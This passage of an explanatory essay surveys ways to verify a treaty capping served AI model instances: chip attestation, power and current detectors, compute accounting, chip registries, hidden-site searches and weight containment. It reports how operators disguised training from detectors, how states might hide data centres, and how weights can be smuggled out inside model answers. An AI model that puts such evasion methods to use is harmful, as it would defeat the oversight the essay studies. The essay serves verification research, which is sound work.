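Both governments would have to trust the chip, but Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would be relying on a key that an American company had installed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of methods for checking that a chip matches its design. It concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and software updates cannot repair a flaw that someone built in at the factory. Cankaya and colleagues designed their own device to avoid the problem. Ansari found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon did not offer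 attested inference through their ordinary interfaces as of May 2026, although Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology as part of their cloud services.

An operator could also prove which model produced an answer without relying on the chip, by publishing a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that reveals neither the model's weights nor the prompt. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but for the largest ones the process takes orders of magnitude too much time and computing for a commercial service.

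### Listening to a data centre's power

A power meter works independently of the chip, and inspectors can install it themselves. During a large training run, thousands of accelerators compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in the same cycle. Serving lacks this regular cycle because requests start and finish at different times.

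Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector that looks for this rhythm (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, October 2026). It cuts a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then finds the strongest path through the pieces that doesn't jump between frequencies. The path can drift, because overheating chips and congested networks change the speed of a real training run. The detector flags training if the path is strong enough, with the threshold set so that it would also flag 1 percent of records without a large training run.

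The power records were simulated because none were available from a real data centre. When the simulated operator made no attempt to hide, the detector flagged at least 96 percent of the records that contained a large training run. A simpler test, which looks for a fixed frequency, fell from 98 percent to 23 percent as the rhythm in the power records drifted more. A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

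The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising training. The most effective kept 73 percent of the five-minute records from being flagged. But a test that combined a full day's records caught 87 percent of the runs disguised this way, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. In a real but tiny training experiment on one accelerator, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. A cheat would have to hide that extra computing too, although nobody knows whether a large model would need as much of it.

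The detector identifies only the kind of work being done, and only indirectly. A scientific program that repeats a cycle about once a second could set it off, as could servers that only read prompts in a steady stream. The researchers built the serving half of the simulation themselves and had not checked it against measurements, so a real data centre might produce more false alarms.

Another limitation is that the study looked for training hidden behind declared inference, which inspectors would need to detect under a ban on large training runs. But under a cap on instances, an operator would be more likely to declare training or scientific work and run extra instances. Inspectors might be suspicious of a hall declared as training that had no rhythm, but the study did not test that case.

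### Measuring the current to one chip

Sensors closer to the chip give more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the cable that supplies most of the power to one Nvidia H200. The recordings cover 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, trained a small model, ran that model to answer requests, or ran unrelated programs.

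Earlier researchers had used labelled examples to teach classifiers to recognise training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy with measurements of electrical current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent with readings from the chips' own sensors. Both were less accurate against some disguises, with accuracy falling to 43 percent in one case. Such classifiers can also fail on new equipment or new workloads. When Kimpson tested his own recordings with a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, it labelled every stretch of prompt-reading as training.

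Kimpson took the opposite approach and trained his detector only on recordings of the permitted work, which was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The detector flagged any five-second window of current that differed too much from those recordings. Kimpson set the cut-off at the value exceeded by 5 percent of the windows in a separate recording of permitted work. The detector raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of the last five windows.

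While developing the method, Kimpson found that the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, he mixed 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into ordinary serving. The detector caught them all, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

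The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms while it was answering requests, but with so little data the true rate during that work could be as high as six an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 accelerators would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would need a far lower rate, or they would have to monitor only a small sample of chips.

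Kimpson's experiment was also small, using one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. A commercial operator might serve dozens of models, and inspectors would need a recording of every permitted kind of work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm stayed on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. When the recordings came from a single day, the detector flagged 29 percent of ordinary answer-writing on other days.

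Inspectors would notice those failures. A more serious failure is that the detector can miss hidden training, with no visible sign, if the recordings include work that should not be there. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the detector with work they know is forbidden. He likens the recording to the template in warhead verification, a genuine warhead that inspectors compare with others. The difficulty in warhead verification is proving that the template is genuine.

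An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. It does not identify a model or show how many instances were running. Kimpson's detector was in alarm almost all the time when the chip ran unrelated programs. He suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation. The method could also catch instances running in a hall declared for training, since they would not resemble the declared work. Kimpson did not test this, or whether the detector would notice an operator replacing one model with another.

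### Adding up the hardware

Without attestation, inspectors would have to work out the number of instances indirectly. Token records could give a minimum. If tests showed that one instance of the hypothetical operator's model could write at most 1,000 tokens a second, and the records showed 2.5 million a second, then at least 2,500 instances must have been running. This minimum would not include idle instances or those doing unrecorded work.

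To find a maximum, inspectors could add up the hardware, an approach that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors would re-run samples of each declared job to learn how much computing it needs. They would then compare the sum with what the data centre could have done, using power measurements to estimate the total. The invented operator's figures might look like this:

| Declared use | Accelerators declared | Accelerators the checked work explains |
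|---|---|---|
| Serving the model | 40,000 | 39,000 |
| Training | 25,000 | 24,000 |
| Scientific simulation | 15,000 | 14,000 |
| Cloud customers | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 90,000 |

The unexplained 10,000 accelerators could hold 625 more instances, a quarter of the declared number. Many would have an innocent explanation, such as repairs or customers who rent chips and leave them idle, and power readings could help show which were idle. According to Kimpson, a related study found that power draw limits how much hidden computing is possible much more tightly once inspectors can re-run the declared work. Inspectors would also need to know how fast the declared work could have run, because an operator could understate its speed. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

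The margin of error in accounting for computing matters more for a cap on instances than for a ban on large training runs. A hidden training run would need a large block of computing for weeks, and an unexplained 10 percent might not be enough, but extra instances can run on whatever computing is unaccounted for.

### What commercial services already have

Companies that serve AI models already monitor and restrict their customers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari sorted twenty ways of governing inference into six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. He rated how ready each was for use, relying on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon.

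| Ansari's rating | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial components in production | 15 | Token counts for each request, customer accounts, output filters, rate limits, suspension of access |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Attested inference, sorting requests by which parts of a model they activate |
| Five to ten years of research | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs, a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
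| Speculative | 1 | Energy use for each request |

The first row means that companies sell or use a working component, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, all four companies count the tokens in every request, but an inspector who used those counts would be trusting the operator's own records.

Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of opponent, which combined three levels of capability with four roles. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources. Against a highly capable, state-level operator, seventeen were inadequate and the other three (attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of software tools, and rate limits) were only partly effective. Most of the mechanisms work only if the company running the service cooperates, and a state can run models on its own hardware, outside any commercial service.

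The last result matters most for a treaty, because the inspected party is a state. Ansari rated tools that operators run themselves, not meters or network taps belonging to inspectors, so the result does not show that verification is impossible. His "speculative" rating for power monitoring applies to measuring the energy used by each request, whereas the October and November studies used power and current to recognise a kind of work. The ratings rest largely on his own judgement. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with him on five.

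### What inspectors would learn

A New START warhead inspection revealed very little, because inspectors saw only covered reentry vehicles and the warheads never left the host's custody. Checking a data centre would risk exposing more information, though the hashes need not reveal much.

If each hash covered only one token, inspectors could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens a model uses and read every answer by matching the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess groups of up to about seven tokens in a month if the text made sense. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or computing each hash over a longer run of packets. Inspectors could still tell how busy the data centre was from the number of hashes it produced.

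The operator's own archive is a greater danger to customers, because the operator would have to keep their prompts and answers for as long as inspectors could ask for them. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and lets some customers choose to have no data kept. A treaty that required a year's records would end such arrangements. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. He writes that it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws, including the European Union's, would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful.

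Re-running work exposes the model, since the secure facility needs a copy of the weights. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides guard. Cankaya and colleagues point to another design, in which the operator re-runs the work inside attested hardware, with controls on what can leave. That would keep the weights with the operator, but it would bring back the problem of trusting the chip.

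Power and current readings would not directly reveal prompts or weights, but inspectors would collect them continuously, whereas New START's inspectors made only short visits. A continuous power record would add to Daley's worry about revealing when laboratories run their largest experiments, because it could also show how long a training run lasted and when it failed. Kimpson's method would also require the operator to declare every kind of work it did and let inspectors record each one.

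A treaty could reduce this exposure by letting inspectors see only the alarms, much as the neutron test showed them little more than whether a reading had crossed a threshold. Both sides would then have to trust the box that turned the power readings into alarms. Cankaya and colleagues' splitters would help the operator trust the box, because they show the operator everything that the inspectors receive, but the inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the box was raising every alarm it should.

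## Checking that no model is served elsewhere

Even perfect checks inside declared data centres would not detect a country that copied a model's weights to an undeclared building and ran more instances there. Suppose two countries each agreed to run no more than 2,500 instances, and one of them ran 2,500 at declared sites and another 2,500 at a hidden one. Inspectors could confirm every declared figure and still miss half of that country's instances. A cap on serving therefore needs a count that covers undeclared sites too.

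New START had the same weakness in principle, but hiding a missile force would have been much harder than hiding a served model. Satellites could find silos and submarines, a spare missile was of little use without a launcher, and each side gave notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory. An accelerator needs only electricity, cooling and a copy of the weights to serve a model.

Researchers have proposed several ways to close the gap. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave rough estimates of how feasible each one is and how long it would take, assuming that governments strongly wanted an agreement to work.

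| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is | High | Under 1 year |
| Visits to data centres to count chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
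| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
| Keeping weights inside the data centre that trained them | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Restrictions on nearly all AI chips | Medium | 2–6 years |

The quickest measures look for chips, buildings and people. Those that would control copies of a model take longest.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list other bottlenecks, such as the three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators and the one Dutch company, ASML, that makes the lithography machines for printing the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work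 today, partly because governments could halt production if tracking failed. They also think nobody could now build a secret factory for leading chips, and that this will probably remain true for some years.

This would be closer to START than to New START. Under START, American monitors watched the Votkinsk missile plant. Scher and Thiergart cite START's monitoring rules as a precedent for watching data centres.

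A registry would still depend on owners reporting each sale and move, so inspectors would need to check in person that a sample of chips was where the registry listed it. Governments could make this easier by moving chips into a few sites. Companies and universities could still own their chips and use them remotely.

Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies, which would show roughly how far away it was. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable states. They think engineers could instead attach a small secure processor to each chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. This would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce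 and install.

Meters built into the chips to count their operations would take longer. Ansari's 2026 survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated in so few companies for much longer than that.

None of this would locate the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think governments could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

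If a registry captured every new chip, governments would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Customs and bank records could help. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need. They add that a cheat could buy through shell companies, use older chips or make its own.

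### Finding sites that nobody declared

Large data centres are easy to recognise. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100 chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they draw about ten megawatts and need cooling towers or large chiller plants. Few buildings that small have a cooling tower. One researcher's satellite-image classifier recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

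Below that size, the signs quickly become harder to detect. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of rooftop chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are no more useful than images at that scale, since the site would use about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

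These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues describe how a state might put a data centre underground, pump its heat into a lake or the sea, or build it inside a power plant, but they consider infrared imaging promising because heat is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think a state could hide 5,000 chips, which would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They also think a search for buildings might be effective only for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

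At 16 accelerators per instance, the figure used for the invented operator, these sizes convert into instances as follows.

| Hidden accelerators | Instances | Share of a 2,500 cap | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.2% | Very good |
| 1,000 | 62 | 2.5% | Good |
| 5,000 | 312 | 12% | Good for a state that tries |
| 10,000 | 625 | 25% | Poor without concealment, possible with it |
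| 100,000 | 6,250 | 250% | Poor, but not zero |
| 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 2,500% | Unlikely at one site, but about this many chips are untraced |

One site of 1,000 chips would hardly matter, but 25 such sites could run about 1,550 instances, or 62 percent of the cap. Scattering chips this way would slow a training run but hardly affect serving.

The shares also depend on the size of the cap. If each country could run 250,000 instances, which would occupy four million accelerators, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would add only 0.25 percent. All the untraced chips together would add 25 percent. A loose cap is therefore much easier to verify than a tight one, though it also restrains less.

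A cheater would also need a use for the hidden instances. If it sold access to the public, its customers would expose the violation. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders could often infer from economic effects that a country was using powerful AI, but that AI research and cyber operations might leave few signs. Extra instances would also be most valuable for these activities.

### Inspectors and insiders

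New START's inspectors could visit only sites that the two sides had listed, so a treaty limiting served AI models would also need a right to inspect suspicious buildings. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, once concentrated its inspections on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and the agency can now investigate suspect sites much more easily in countries that accept its stricter form. It finds these sites through leads such as satellite images and tips from national intelligence agencies.

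Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such "challenge" inspections. These would work better for a large building than for a container, which a truck could move before inspectors arrived. A government might also refuse to open a site on a military base. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise building AI data centres well away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspections reveal fewer unrelated secrets.

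Insiders could reveal a site that satellites had missed. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. An AI programme would also have to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, and Scher and Thiergart suggest guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. Because a government could still stop its staff from reporting, Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly interview them in person.

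Whistleblowers would probably help most against a large hidden site, which needs buyers, builders and electricians as well as engineers, and less against a container of chips, which a few people could run. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking. Tracking them would help little against hidden serving, because running a finished model takes far less expertise than training one.

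### Keeping the weights in a few places

Inspectors would not have to search every building for running copies of a model if they could be sure that its weights had never left a few known sites. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to monitor all of a model's running copies. The weights would stay in the data centre that trained the model, or in a few others, and inspectors would watch those sites closely.

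Ordinary security protects a company from outsiders, but the company or its government might smuggle the weights out. Scher and Thiergart therefore want security that works even against the country that runs the data centre. They cite work suggesting that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. Monitoring would also have to begin before training finished, because inspectors would have no way of knowing about a copy made earlier.

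A thief can also smuggle weights out of a guarded site by hiding them in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a separate server meant to detect this. Much like the secure facility in the previous section, the server re-runs a sample of logged requests, and it looks for suspicious differences from the original answers. It must choose the requests unpredictably, or a thief could hide data in the answers it won't check.

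Re-running would not detect a model carried out on a hard drive, so inspectors would also need to search people and equipment at the exits. In a treaty, the operator could not be the only one running the checking server, because the operator might be the one stealing the model.

Scher and Thiergart also mention two speculative alternatives. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them, but those chips might not keep the key safe. Alternatively, a central, monitored data centre could perform one small part of every calculation, so that copies elsewhere would not work on their own. That method would fail if a cheat could rebuild the missing part. A broader approach would restrict nearly all AI chips to approved models. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this could give strong guarantees, because it would be difficult to bring every chip under control.

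### Published weights

Containment cannot work for a model whose weights the developer has published. Under New START, each missile had an owner that could declare it, move it and take it out of service. Neither the developer of a published model nor its government can do any of this for copies that other people hold.

Negotiators would have to decide which country's total should include copies of a published model. If the copies counted toward the total of the developer's country, that total would depend on what people abroad were running, which nobody could work out. It would be better to count them where the chips are. If a Chinese company published a model and American firms ran 500 instances of it on 8,000 accelerators in the United States, those 500 would count toward the American total, and inspectors could find most of them in declared data centres.

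This rule would still miss instances in countries outside the treaty and instances on laptops and other hardware too small or ordinary to register.

A treaty could not simply leave published models out of the cap, because a country could then publish a model to serve as many copies as it liked. Published weights would also make it easier to cheat at a hidden site, since no one would need to smuggle a model out of a guarded data centre. If inspectors found such a site in a third country, the weights would not show which government was behind it. Counting all accelerators, regardless of which model they run, would avoid most of these problems but would still miss hidden and unregistered chips.

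### Could AI be as verifiable as nuclear weapons?

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than ones that nuclear arms control had overcome. For each likely objection, he looked for a nuclear agreement that had faced something as difficult. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. By his rough calculations, inspections would cost about the same as those that countries already accept under non-proliferation treaties, or less.

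He recommended that engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they were computing, and that governments set up a limited verification system that they could expand quickly. Nuclear verification grew in this way. The two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones.

Baker limited his claim to training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and to verification through mechanisms built into those chips. His argument still looks reasonable for that purpose, though the mechanisms are not ready. The 2025 report by Baker and colleagues was also limited to large-scale use of chips, and treated the search for hidden data centres and scattered chips as a separate task.

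Later studies give less reason to extend the argument to serving. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Scher and Thiergart think governments should treat AI chips as seriously as nuclear material, but they expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because the chips look much like other computers. A radiation detector at a border has some chance of finding smuggled plutonium, but chips emit nothing comparable, and weights can cross a border over the internet. Serving can violate a cap with as few as 16 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

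How much this matters depends on how much error a treaty could accept. Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering leaves evidence, rather than try to make tampering impossible. American officials judged New START by whether they could detect a militarily significant breach. A cap of several hundred thousand instances could probably meet a similar standard if governments had registered most of the chips, but a cap of 2,500 could not, because untraced chips could run 25 times that many.

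Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system applies to both cases. Inspectors may later have to find every chip sold before a registry exists, so starting the registry years before any treaty would leave them far fewer to look for.
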